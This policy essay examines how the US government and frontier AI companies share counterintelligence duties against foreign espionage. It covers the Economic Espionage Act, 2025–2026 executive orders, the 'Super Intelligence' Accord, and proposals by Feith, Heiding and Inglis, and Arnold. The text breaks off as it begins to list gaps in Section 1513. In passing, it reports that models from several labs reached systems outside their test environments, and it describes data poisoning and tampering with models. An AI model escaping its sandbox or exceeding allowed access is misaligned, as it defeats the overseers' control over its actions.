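# Counterintelligence for US AI Development: Strategy, Security and Public-Private Partnership

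## What counterintelligence means and what an AI company has to protect

Counterintelligence is the work of finding out what foreign intelligence services are doing against you, and of stopping or misleading them. For most of the twentieth century, US counterintelligence guarded secrets that belonged to the government or its weapons makers, such as codes, war plans, bomb designs and the names of spies. Over the past decade, American officials have begun to worry about foreign spying on the few private firms that train the most capable AI models. These frontier AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, hold knowledge that other countries want. In December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) said that foreign services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

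The debate is about how much of AI companies' counterintelligence the government should handle, and what it may ask of the companies in return. Few people think the companies should handle it entirely on their own.

### How it differs from cybersecurity and from policing

The official definition of counterintelligence is in Executive Order 12333, which governs the US intelligence agencies. It covers anything officials do to "identify, deceive, exploit, disrupt, or protect against" spying, sabotage and assassination on behalf of foreign powers or terrorists. Jim Baker, a former general counsel of the FBI, used that definition in *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the first of three posts for the legal website Lawfare. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) uses a longer one in its *National Counterintelligence Strategy 2024*, which adds "neutralize" and "warn of" to the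 verbs and foreign "malign influence" to the threats. "Warn of" is probably the verb that matters most to a company, since a company can act on a warning but can't run double agents.

A cybersecurity team defends a network against any attacker, including criminals, teenagers and foreign states, and often doesn't need to know which it is facing, because the patch is the same. A counterintelligence officer starts with a particular adversary. As Baker describes the job, the officer tries to learn who the adversaries are, what they are planning, and whom they have recruited or fooled into helping them. An engineer with a valid password might open files they are authorized to see, then give copies to a foreign intelligence service. Good security software might flag an odd download, but it won't reveal who asked for the files or which colleagues the same service has approached.

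Law enforcement mostly punishes people after the fact. Counterintelligence also uses arrests, but Baker thinks casual observers overstate their importance. Officials can also turn an adversary's agent into a double agent, deport a foreign national, expel a diplomat, supply the evidence for sanctions, publicly expose an operation, or brief the people whom a hostile service is targeting. They can succeed even if nobody goes to jail. Sometimes they prefer not to prosecute, because disrupting an operation can mean losing the source who revealed it.

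Often there is no crime to prosecute. In a speech to university officials, MacIntyre (2024), then executive director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), described a recent email in which a Chinese fund invited a biologist at a US scientific agency to apply for a post in China. It offered a salary of up to $280,000, a housing subsidy and priority school admission for children. MacIntyre said that hiring American scientists may be legal, but the loss to the country is still grave.

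Counterintelligence happens mostly at home, so its wiretaps, searches and undercover sources are partly used on Americans. The FBI misused these powers in the 1960s, against Martin Luther King Jr. among others, and Baker cites that history as one reason for the statutes, Justice Department guidelines and congressional committees that now constrain it. At an AI company, investigators would be watching the company's own staff.

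### What a spy could take, and what a saboteur could spoil

An AI company's valuables are an odd mixture of files, ideas, machinery and people:

- Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever holds the file can run the model without having paid to train it.
- Algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished knowledge of how to train better models. These are often short enough to remember, so an employee can carry them out of the building without carrying anything.
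- Training data, which the company may have spent years collecting and cleaning.
- Plans for chips and data centers, which tell a rival what to build and tell a saboteur where to push.
- The staff, who know things that nobody has written down.
- The integrity of the models: the assurance that a model behaves as its developers intended because nobody has tampered with it.

Baker made a similar list in the second Lawfare post, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). It included algorithms, data, fast computers, sensors, robots and experts. Baker ranked data first, reasoning that even unsophisticated algorithms do well with enough of it. The list is now dated because it omits model weights. Trained models were seldom worth stealing in 2018, but by 2026 a single file of weights could represent a very large investment.

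Theft, recruitment and sabotage threaten these things differently. A thief who copies a weights file leaves the original in place, so a company guarding against theft has to watch for copies going out rather than for missing files. Copying also suits spies, because by Baker's account the ideal operation is one that the victim never notices, and the next best is one that the victim notices but cannot trace.

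Foreign intelligence services recruit people who already have access. Security officials call the danger an insider threat, a term that covers employees whom a foreign service has planted, bribed or coerced as well as those who act alone. ODNI's definition includes insiders who do harm "unwittingly". In MacIntyre's account, a fake headhunter on a networking site might flatter the target, offer paid consulting or ask for a "white paper", and then request information that isn't public. The service might pay for a promising target to travel abroad, where it can compromise the visitor and apply pressure. In October 2023 British officials said that Chinese operatives had used fake LinkedIn profiles to target more than 20,000 people in Britain. A service can also hire an expert instead of seeking secrets, possibly through a front company. Baker points out that an expert hired that way may not know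 who the real employer is.

An AI company has to guard against sabotage as well as theft. Brian Drake, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, described several forms of sabotage in *Protecting American Investments in AI*, an article for the national security website War on the Rocks. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns, and engineers may not notice until the model starts making strange mistakes. Even then they will struggle to find the cause unless they have kept a verified, unmodified copy of the data. A patient intelligence service might leave a reliable system alone for years and attack only once its users had come to trust it. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, testimony to the House intelligence committee in 2026, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, also warned of foreign hardware inside American data centers.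 He cited Deye, a Chinese maker of power inverters, which during a commercial dispute in 2024 remotely disabled equipment it had sold abroad.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, fits none of these categories well. A rival can open accounts, ask the stronger model a large number of questions and train on the answers, without an insider or access to the weights. Feith cites an April 2026 White House statement that foreign entities, mainly in China, were doing this on an industrial scale through tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

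### The agencies

Six federal bodies matter most here, and none is in charge of the whole problem. NCSC, an office under the Director of National Intelligence, writes the national counterintelligence strategy, helps other agencies set up insider-threat programs and prepares threat information for companies. The FBI leads counterintelligence inside the United States and has worked in the field since 1917.

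The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, said in a December 2026 statement that it was working with the AI companies to defend them. The statement also appeared to defend the agency against press reports that it was weighing sweeping restrictions on cryptography research, as The Straits Times noted in *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend* (2026).

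The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, investigates most of the people who need a security clearance, the government's permission to see classified information. It also inspects the contractors that hold such information. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps companies and civilian agencies defend their networks against any attacker, foreign or domestic. These agencies sometimes work together. *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks* (Sanders, 2026) reports that the FBI began a three-month campaign, "Countershift", at the end of November 2026 to help businesses and public agencies resist AI-assisted cyberattacks, and that experts from CISA and the NSA were joining it.

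The newest of the six is the Commerce Department's center for AI testing and standards, known as CAISI until 2026 and now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its parent body is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is typical of the center's work. It requests public comment on a draft about measuring how much an AI system adds to what its users can do. The center's future place in government is uncertain. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials.

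### The Economic Espionage Act

The main criminal law on stolen company secrets is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which created two offenses. Economic espionage is the theft of a trade secret by someone who intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one. An individual can get up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. The second offense, theft of trade secrets, requires no link to a foreign government. Prosecutors must show that the thief intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. The maximum sentence is ten years. The Act also covers attempts and conspiracies to commit either offense.

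Economic espionage and trade secret theft can involve identical acts, but economic espionage also requires a link to a foreign state. Prosecutors who believe they can prove that link may charge both crimes, so that a jury that disagrees can still convict on the lesser offense, trade secret theft. In January 2026 a jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of both. Feith tells Congress to treat the case as a warning as well as a successful prosecution, and asks what government and industry changed afterwards.

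The law protects a secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it and if it is valuable because others don't know it. A company's carelessness therefore weakens the case against anyone who steals from it, and weights that a company posts online for anyone to download are no longer secret. The owner can also sue under a separate statute, but LexBlog's *The High Stakes Game of AI Trade Secrets and Congress's Next Move* (2025) points out that this right applies only in US courts and that the few routes abroad are widely thought impractical. The 1996 Act is for use against a thief who has already been identified and can be reached. It doesn't require a company to guard its secrets well or to tell anyone when it loses them.

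### Why the problem is new

Soviet spies stole technology from the Manhattan Project, a fenced-off government program in the desert. Feith argues that sensitive technology is no longer isolated in this way. During the Cold War, and even after 2001, much of it was held in government laboratories, military sites, classified programs and a fairly small set of defense contractors. Staff at an AI company, by contrast, travel, change jobs, publish papers and work with outside contractors and cloud providers. Feith concedes that this openness helps drive American innovation.

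Evanina (2022), a former head of NCSC, had already told senators that counterintelligence had shifted to companies and universities. At a hearing in July 2026, Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that anyone at China's Ministry of State Security today is "looking at frontier model companies" (Defense One, 2026).

The government's detailed rules for protecting information inside a company are still tied to classified information, which a company usually takes on by signing a contract. A firm that builds a missile guidance system for the Pentagon accepts inspections and cleared staff under its contract. Frontier AI companies sell to defense and intelligence agencies, but they mostly fund their core research privately, for commercial purposes, and hold no classified contract for it. Inspectors therefore have no authority to examine that research, which is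 what foreign services most want. Feith describes a related problem with startups. A firm can pass what he calls a "counterintelligence threshold" in a few months, when a prototype suddenly works, and the government too often finds out only because the firm wins a defense contract or suffers an intrusion.

The companies have not traditionally faced this sort of adversary. Lyons (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that American firms face a state spy service but handle the threat "like a compliance issue". According to Lyons, executives plan by the quarter, while an espionage operation can run for five years. Lyons is generalizing about American business, so the testimony doesn't show how any particular AI company behaves.

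### Baker's map and Drake's program

Baker's three posts were an early attempt to treat AI as a counterintelligence problem, a question that Baker complained in 2018 had received remarkably little attention. The most practical idea in the series is a "heat map" of the whole AI field, which would record which assets need protecting, how vulnerable each one is, what anyone has done about it and what gaps remain. Baker wanted the map because nobody can defend everything in a free society, and expected adversaries to win "too often" even with good priorities. Baker also saw that officials would have trouble drawing the map because companies guard their information closely, and thought the companies were right to do so. Eight years later, Feith was still asking the intelligence agencies to begin a formal effort to identify the companies that matter.

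The last post, *Counterintelligence Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), considers what adversaries could do with AI of their own. Baker argued that a foreign service with enough stolen data about Americans could predict and manipulate their behavior. It could also learn what normal activity looks like in Washington or Silicon Valley, and so spot the FBI's surveillance teams. Technology stolen from AI companies may therefore help the thieves hide from the agency trying to protect those companies.

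In an article published after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Drake called for a counterintelligence strategy for AI, a security posture and a structure of partnerships. Drake described American counterintelligence as mostly reactive and short of resources, and said that the rest of the intelligence community regarded it as "a paranoid sect". NCSC had last updated its guide for corporations in 2013, and the guide did not contain the phrase "artificial intelligence". The FBI's office for dealing with industry had no mission to protect AI from foreign intelligence.

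The main proposals were these:

- Focus on China, with Russia a distant second. Drake cited estimates that China spent between $1.6 billion and $5.4 billion on civilian AI research in 2018 alone, while Russia planned about $3.9 billion for the five years to 2024.
- Recruit foreign partners the way an intelligence officer recruits sources, by asking what access each one offers and how likely it is to betray you. Drake noted that the Pentagon's 16-nation AI forum had no African member.
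- Equip industry to detect, report and stop espionage, share the resulting threat data with agencies and allies, and use the government's offensive cyber powers against attackers in partnership with companies.

The third proposal, the most radical, is the one that matters for frontier AI companies. Drake wanted industry to be "an equal partner with friendly intelligence services", with an operational role, but the article doesn't specify who would authorize an attack on a foreign network or who would answer for a mistaken one. It also conflates protecting AI companies with protecting the AI that intelligence agencies use, and much of its detail about poisoned data concerns the latter. Drake had by then left government to become federal chief technology officer of Accrete.AI Government, an AI vendor. The article's recommendation that government and industry use AI to find threats may well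 be right, but following it would also benefit vendors like Accrete.

### What the national strategy says

The government has a counterintelligence strategy, though not the one Drake asked for. President Biden signed the current document in August 2024. The sixth of its nine goals is to protect critical technology and economic security. Under that goal, the strategy names China as the country of greatest concern and lists cyber espionage, embedded researchers, front companies and investments as methods to expect. In response, ODNI promises better intelligence on foreign efforts to acquire American technology, closer partnerships with companies and universities so that warnings reach them, and improved procedures for spotting malign foreign investment.

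Goal 6 covers AI through a footnote that lists it first among critical technologies, along with biotechnology, semiconductors and robotics. Elsewhere, the strategy describes AI mostly as a tool for adversaries or for the officers trying to catch them. No goal deals specifically with frontier AI companies. The strategy's instructions apply only to federal departments, and private companies are asked only to cooperate.

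The 2024 strategy was written to last three years, until August 2027, and no newer one seems to have replaced it. NCSC still featured it on its website in September 2026. By then the center had partly filled the gap Drake complained about by publishing security advice for emerging technology companies in October 2024 and a bulletin on protecting Western tech startups in September 2025. Companies are free to ignore all of this guidance. In December 2026, after a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia over a suspected Chinese spy, the law professors Deeks and Eichensehr (2026), in *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence*, urged Congress to investigate which other companies were at risk and push them to improve their defenses.

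## The case for voluntary partnership

The Trump administration thinks AI companies should stay free to ignore the government's security advice. On this view, the companies know their own systems best, have every reason to guard them, and can change their defenses faster than a regulator can change its rules, so agencies should warn them about foreign spies and help when asked. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on September 29, 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

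### Why help might work better than orders

A security rule can only protect the assets that the people who write it know about. Baker's 2018 list of AI assets put data first and left out model weights. If Congress had turned that list into law, companies might have spent years securing their datasets while the weights stayed on ordinary servers. The engineers who train a model know which files have become worth stealing before federal officials do.

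The companies also have a financial reason to protect their model weights, even without government inspectors. They earn back the cost of training a model by selling access to it, and a rival with stolen weights could undercut them.

Binding rules might also make companies less candid. If calling the FBI about an engineer suspected of spying could start an inquiry into the company's own failures, its lawyers may well advise waiting, which would give the spy more time. Rules could also reinforce the habit, which Lyons described to the Senate, of treating a state spy service as a compliance problem. A company might pass every inspection and still miss a spy who is posing as a recruiter to get close to its engineers.

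The best recent example supporting this view is Anthropic's handling of Mythos, a model that proved extremely good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Anthropic at first gave access only to a handful of large technology and Wall Street companies, and in early June 2026 announced that it would add 150 organizations. It began restricting access before the president had signed any order on the subject, so a company will sometimes hold back a dangerous product voluntarily, presumably at some cost in sales. The example is weaker evidence that companies will protect themselves against espionage, since a company can choose its customers carefully and still have poor internal security.

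### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The administration set out its general approach in the AI Action Plan. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, hosts an unofficial copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), and classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector.

The plan comes closest to counterintelligence in a short passage on protecting commercial and government AI innovations. It recommends that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI testing center and the intelligence agencies work with leading developers so that the companies can protect themselves against hackers, insider threats and other dangers. The plan doesn't specify what this work would involve, so agencies could brief a company's security chief once a year or help screen job applicants.

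The plan proposes a center, led by Homeland Security, to share warnings about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. Banks and power companies already have similar centers. The plan also recommends technical standards for high-security data centers, though only for military and intelligence use, and calls for keeping foreign adversaries' equipment out of the infrastructure behind American AI. Feith illustrated the danger of such equipment with Chinese power inverters.

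The plan doesn't oblige a company to do anything. It contains no standard for vetting staff and no duty to report a theft.

### The order of June 2, 2026

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, recounts that President Trump rejected a draft of the order on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, raised concerns. The version Trump signed twelve days later was more modest. Among other changes, it gave the government 30 days instead of 90 to examine a new model before others got it. Sacks called this "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. BGR thought some people might object to the 30 days but considered a voluntary framework "a workable starting point".

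The policy statement in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), includes protecting American "intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". This is the order's only reference to foreign theft, and it gives agencies no specific instructions for addressing it.

Most of the instructions concern cyberattacks. Trump told the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the committee that oversees national security computer systems to prioritize defending government networks. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, in which AI companies and infrastructure operators could volunteer to help find software flaws and distribute the patches. This is a useful form of information sharing, but the information is about software, so a company wouldn't learn from it that a foreign service has approached three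 of its engineers.

Under the executive order, companies can let the government examine their most capable models before release, subject to suitable terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. This is the order's only mention of insider risk, and the most natural reading is that the terms protect a company's model while officials have it. They are sensible, since a company handing over its best unreleased product has reason to worry about spies and leakers inside the government, but they do little to address spies inside the company. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) suggests that the order may also highlight the importance of insider-risk controls for AI developers and other technology companies. It may do so to the extent that a careful general counsel will notice the phrase, but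 no agency can enforce it against these companies.

The section on criminals has a similar slant. Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize the laws on identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud, and any others that apply, when someone uses AI to break into a computer. The instruction doesn't list the Economic Espionage Act, and it doesn't cover an engineer who copies secret files using a valid password and no AI.

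The order names neither the FBI nor NCSC, the two bodies with the most obvious counterintelligence role. The agencies it puts in charge, including the NSA and CISA, specialize mainly in networks. This fits the order's stated purpose. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by listing stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. Trump was responding to models that could hack, and any counterintelligence benefit was secondary.

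### The September order and the Accord

Trump signed another order on September 29, 2026, and announced an agreement with industry the same day. The two are easy to confuse because both use the term "Super Intelligence", but the order has no evident bearing on espionage. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", and *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that federal agencies are to use the new term in official documents and communications.

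The agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has more substance. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the two-page text. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to establish:

- Internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use. The risks to watch include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into systems.
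- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

None of the four layers in this account covers foreign intelligence services, staff vetting or the theft of weights, or requires companies to pass threat information to the government, although the signers did agree to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice on AI safety. These omissions make sense because the agreement was prompted by recent disclosures from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached systems outside a test environment. The signers therefore had reason to worry more about models escaping than about espionage. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026)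 quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as saying that the idea was to give people confidence "that the technology works in the way that we intend".

The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Yet the signers accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

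### The deadlines of December 3

The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company then promised to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. Each also promised to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027, and to aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

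None of these promises explicitly covers security against spies. The closest is the promise of roadmaps, which will cover fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), a brief item on a Chinese financial news site. But "cybersecurity" here could mean stopping a model from helping people hack, which is how the Accord uses the word, or stopping hackers from gaining access to the model. A company could probably meet all five commitments without vetting any more employees or moving its weights to a safer place.

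Some of the controls might still help. A company that records everything its models do on the internal network is already partway to recording what its staff do there. But the outside auditors will also be insiders, with access to sensitive systems and another employer, and a foreign intelligence service might find them easier to recruit than the company's own engineers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an article about what its headline calls a "giant loophole" in the Accord, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and so has an interest in the answer, but the question is also a fair one for counterintelligence.

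### The confidential review framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to decide how to examine new models. They were to build classified tests of hacking ability. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director would then decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could ask whether a model qualified and, if it did, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump specified that this part of the order does not authorize a mandatory license or permit.

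Officials finished the framework by August 1 but didn't publish it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, who said it concentrates on the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes some sense, because nobody needs to steal a published file. But the framework is meant to assess hacking ability, and a foreign intelligence service can use an open model's abilities as easily as anyone else. The case for the exemption therefore depends on open models staying behind the leading American ones, as they were in August.

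The secrecy soon drew complaints. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers criticized the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" in August. In September, more than 25 organizations from left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. Officials had shown it to selected technology companies but had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) gives the coalition's argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies because only they know the rules. A startup that hopes to build a covered model a year from now, for example, can't plan for the test without knowing what it involves.

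The administration generally answers worries about its role by saying that participation is voluntary. This answers part of the complaint, since a small developer can release its model without ever reading the framework. A defender of the administration could add that some of the secrecy is necessary, because a published test of hacking ability would show adversaries what the NSA worries about most. That is a reason to classify the tests, but a much weaker reason to withhold procedural details such as how a company applies, how long officials may keep a model and who in the government can see it.

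### Who counts as a trusted partner

The order also provides for "trusted partners", organizations that get a covered model early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers use the model. Under the order, the developer and the government choose these partners together, though in practice the government may have the larger say. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a July 2026 CNBC report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had previously run their own early-access programs, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, but their partner lists now needed government approval. The White House still described participation as "voluntary", but CNBC's sources disagreed.

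Places in the program are valuable. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but reports confusion about how the program works. The value of membership makes the complaint about large companies harder to answer. A firm can't escape the program's effects by declining to volunteer, because its competitors may be patching their systems with a model it isn't allowed to use.

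The list also matters for counterintelligence because every partner adds people who can query an unreleased model, and one of them could collect the answers for distillation. Careful selection could reduce that danger, and the government is better placed than a company to know which applicants have hidden foreign ties. But the order doesn't require a check for such ties or set criteria for who is trustworthy. Screening for foreign influence would be the clearest case of the government supplying what companies lack, though it would also look much like a command.

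### When a company has too little to lose

The weakest part of the case for voluntary partnership is the claim that companies have every reason to guard their systems. A company has reason to spend on security only up to what it would lose from a theft, and most of its American customers will keep paying even after a thief copies its weights. The rest of the country may lose much more if a foreign military uses the copy to write cyberattacks or design weapons.

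A company can have good financial reasons to reject a safeguard that would be worth its cost to the country as a whole. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a theft by five percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion, the safeguard saves it an average of $50 million a year, so a sensible executive turns it down. If the same theft would cost the rest of the country another $5 billion, the total saving is $300 million a year, and the country would want the company to buy it. A better FBI briefing about the risk to the company wouldn't change the decision, because the executive has already weighed that risk correctly. Competition also discourages safeguards, because a company that slows its researchers with extra security may fall behind one that doesn't.

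The size of this gap is an empirical question. The administration's view would be weaker if companies refused costly measures that the intelligence agencies had urged on them, if the roadmaps due on December 31 left out theft, or if the public kept learning from prosecutors and reporters about thefts that the companies had disclosed to nobody.

Underinvestment alone doesn't show that the government should mandate a safeguard, because it could pay for the safeguard instead. In the example, a subsidy of a little over $50 million would change the executive's mind. Supporters of voluntary partnership should find this attractive, but the administration has offered little such funding. The June order directs budget officials to look for grant money for applicants developing AI tools that find software flaws, but it sets aside nothing for staff vetting or isolated computers at a frontier company.

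## The case for binding security duties with government help

A company could use a subsidy to buy better locks, but not to find out which of its engineers a foreign service has approached. The government is much more likely to know, because it can lawfully intercept a foreign service's messages and recruit sources inside it. Feith told the House Intelligence Committee that frontier AI companies face states "with capabilities and intelligence that no private company can match". But the government doesn't run the companies' servers or choose their staff. People who hold the middle view therefore propose that agencies supply classified warnings, vetting and investigators, and that companies in return meet enforceable security standards.

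### Feith's graduated offer

Feith's testimony is the fullest statement of this view. It starts from the "counterintelligence threshold", the point past which a company is worth spying on. A company might cross it if its new material turns out to be essential to missile production, for example, and a startup might cross it if the armed forces come to depend on its satellites.

When a company crosses the threshold, officials would at first offer it voluntary help: better threat intelligence, a named counterintelligence contact, a security assessment, advice on insider threats, help against hackers, and help in judging foreign investors and partners. Feith doesn't want to turn every promising startup into a classified defense contractor, so stronger obligations would begin only when a company received classified information, a sensitive contract or some other government access.

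The proposal's weak point is that Feith calls for "identifiable thresholds" but doesn't specify any. Officials can count the chips a company has bought, but they can't easily tell from outside that a few of its researchers have just found a much cheaper way to train a model. A government list of every company that has recently become worth spying on would also be valuable to spies if they stole it.

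### The compact with frontier companies

Frontier AI companies crossed any sensible threshold long ago, and Feith proposes a lasting security compact between them and the government. The government would provide classified threat intelligence, help with vetting and investigations, and fast coordination after an incident. The companies would meet "serious standards" for privileged access, system monitoring, supplier security and breach response.

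The compact would also cover distillation. Feith wants companies to check customers' identities, limit how fast an account can query a model, look for coordinated use through resellers, and cut off offenders quickly. A company can do most of this alone, but it can't see what the same customers are doing at its competitors, which is one reason to share intelligence.

Feith doesn't specify who would inspect the companies or what would happen to one that fell short. Feith does urge Congress to include counterintelligence in any federal framework for frontier AI, and a regulator could presumably use that framework to enforce the standards. Without such a law, the compact would be much like the voluntary Accord, except that companies would get better security advice.

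It is one of five priorities in the testimony:

- Create a technology counterintelligence mission, led by the intelligence agencies, to find the companies crossing the threshold and learn how China is targeting them.
- Protect frontier AI through the compact.
- Protect the land around sensitive sites, and treat large data centers as critical parts of the power grid.
- Keep the American lead in computing power, so that China can't "buy, rent, smuggle, steal, or build" its way around export controls.
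- Rebuild American and allied manufacturing of drones, power inverters, transformers and other hardware that the country would otherwise buy from China.

Feith supports the third priority, which may seem remote from spying, by citing an accident on July 22, 2026. A routine fault in Northern Virginia caused about 3,800 megawatts of data-center demand to switch from the grid to backup power, and voltage and frequency swung as far away as Chicago. A saboteur with remote access to enough power equipment might be able to cause the same thing deliberately. The fifth priority is industrial policy, and a company's security chief can do nothing about it.

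### How binding the duties should be

Fred Heiding, a security researcher, and Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, argue more explicitly for mandatory rules. Their Foreign Affairs article, *America's Endangered AI* (Heiding and Inglis, 2026), calls for a single binding set of minimum controls on how frontier companies store weights, run training and manage insiders' access. They compare these controls to the rules for nuclear security and for the core of the financial system.

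They also propose that Congress designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, which they expect would let CISA set and enforce basic requirements and receive mandatory incident reports. But designation alone doesn't usually give CISA enforcement power, so Congress would have to write that power into the law.

In return, Heiding and Inglis propose that the government help AI companies. Some employees would get security clearances, and the companies would get priority access to federal resources. A company that required several people to approve any access to its most sensitive weights would face less regulatory liability, and the government could make the same safeguard a condition of federal contracts and export privileges.

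Their most useful idea is to separate the officials who respond to incidents from those who prosecute, so that a company can ask for help without inviting an investigation of itself. This addresses the worry that rules make companies less candid. Singapore houses its response teams in a digital ministry rather than a security one, and Australia gives its Signals Directorate no legal enforcement powers.

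This should work well for a hacked server but less well for an engineer recruited as a spy, because the FBI, which would handle the engineer's case, is also a police force. Congress could address this by barring prosecutors and regulators from using a company's report against the company, while still letting them use it against the spy.

The article isn't entirely consistent. Heiding and Inglis recommend "soft collaboration", with officials placed inside the companies and an AI Assistance Office to coordinate them, shortly before they ask for binding controls. They also expect the White House's AI Litigation Task Force to help agencies cooperate on AI security, but the president created the task force to challenge state AI laws, as Mills (2026) notes in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*.

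A few months earlier, Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, had gone further in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025), a War on the Rocks article that sorts models into three tiers. Developers of low-risk models would face almost no rules. Developers of intermediate models would have to publish safety information, submit to evaluations and keep weights and new algorithms secret. Developers of high-risk models would work in data centers that the government audits, with staff it has vetted and cleared, and a new classification system would treat the models as state secrets.

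Arnold rejects the argument that companies already have enough reason to act responsibly. He says they still operate like commercial technology firms, although rival intelligence services treat them as strategic sites. He is equally doubtful about a compromise proposed by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that would require companies to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold, who has written books on the harms of government secrecy, values disclosure but points out that it doesn't prevent theft. He wants the government to share the cost of security as a "strategic co-investment", which would help with underinvestment.

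Arnold classifies companies by what their models can do, such as planning strategically or acting without supervision, while Feith goes by how important the company is. A small firm with a brilliant training method but no powerful model would fall in Arnold's lowest tier, yet a foreign intelligence service might want its research notes more than most companies' model weights. Feith's criterion is therefore better for counterintelligence, though Arnold's is easier to write into a statute.

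Companies may not welcome binding security duties. In Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026), Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the AI Now Institute, says that AI companies handle technology key to defense without the security and oversight expected of defense contractors. Ibrahim adds that some AI companies might not want the governance those contractors accept.

AI companies have a respectable reason for reluctance as well as a selfish one. A defense contractor depends on one customer, and that customer can press it on matters unrelated to security. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in early 2026 over the company's limits on military use of its models. A company that watched that dispute might well hesitate to let the same department inspect its staff.

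### Section 1513 and the Pentagon's contracts

Congress has already enacted one way to bind AI companies to security requirements, but it applies only through Pentagon contracts. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires the secretary of defense to develop a cyber and physical security framework for the AI systems that the Pentagon acquires (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The secretary must then change the purchasing rules so that companies developing, deploying, storing or hosting those systems have to follow the framework.

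The definition covers model weights, source code, training data and details of the methods used to build the system. The strictest requirements must give the most capable systems protection similar to that of the government's national security systems. According to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, the framework is also to become part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the Pentagon's existing scheme for assessing contractors that handle certain regulated data.

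The section has some large gaps from a counterintelligence point of view:

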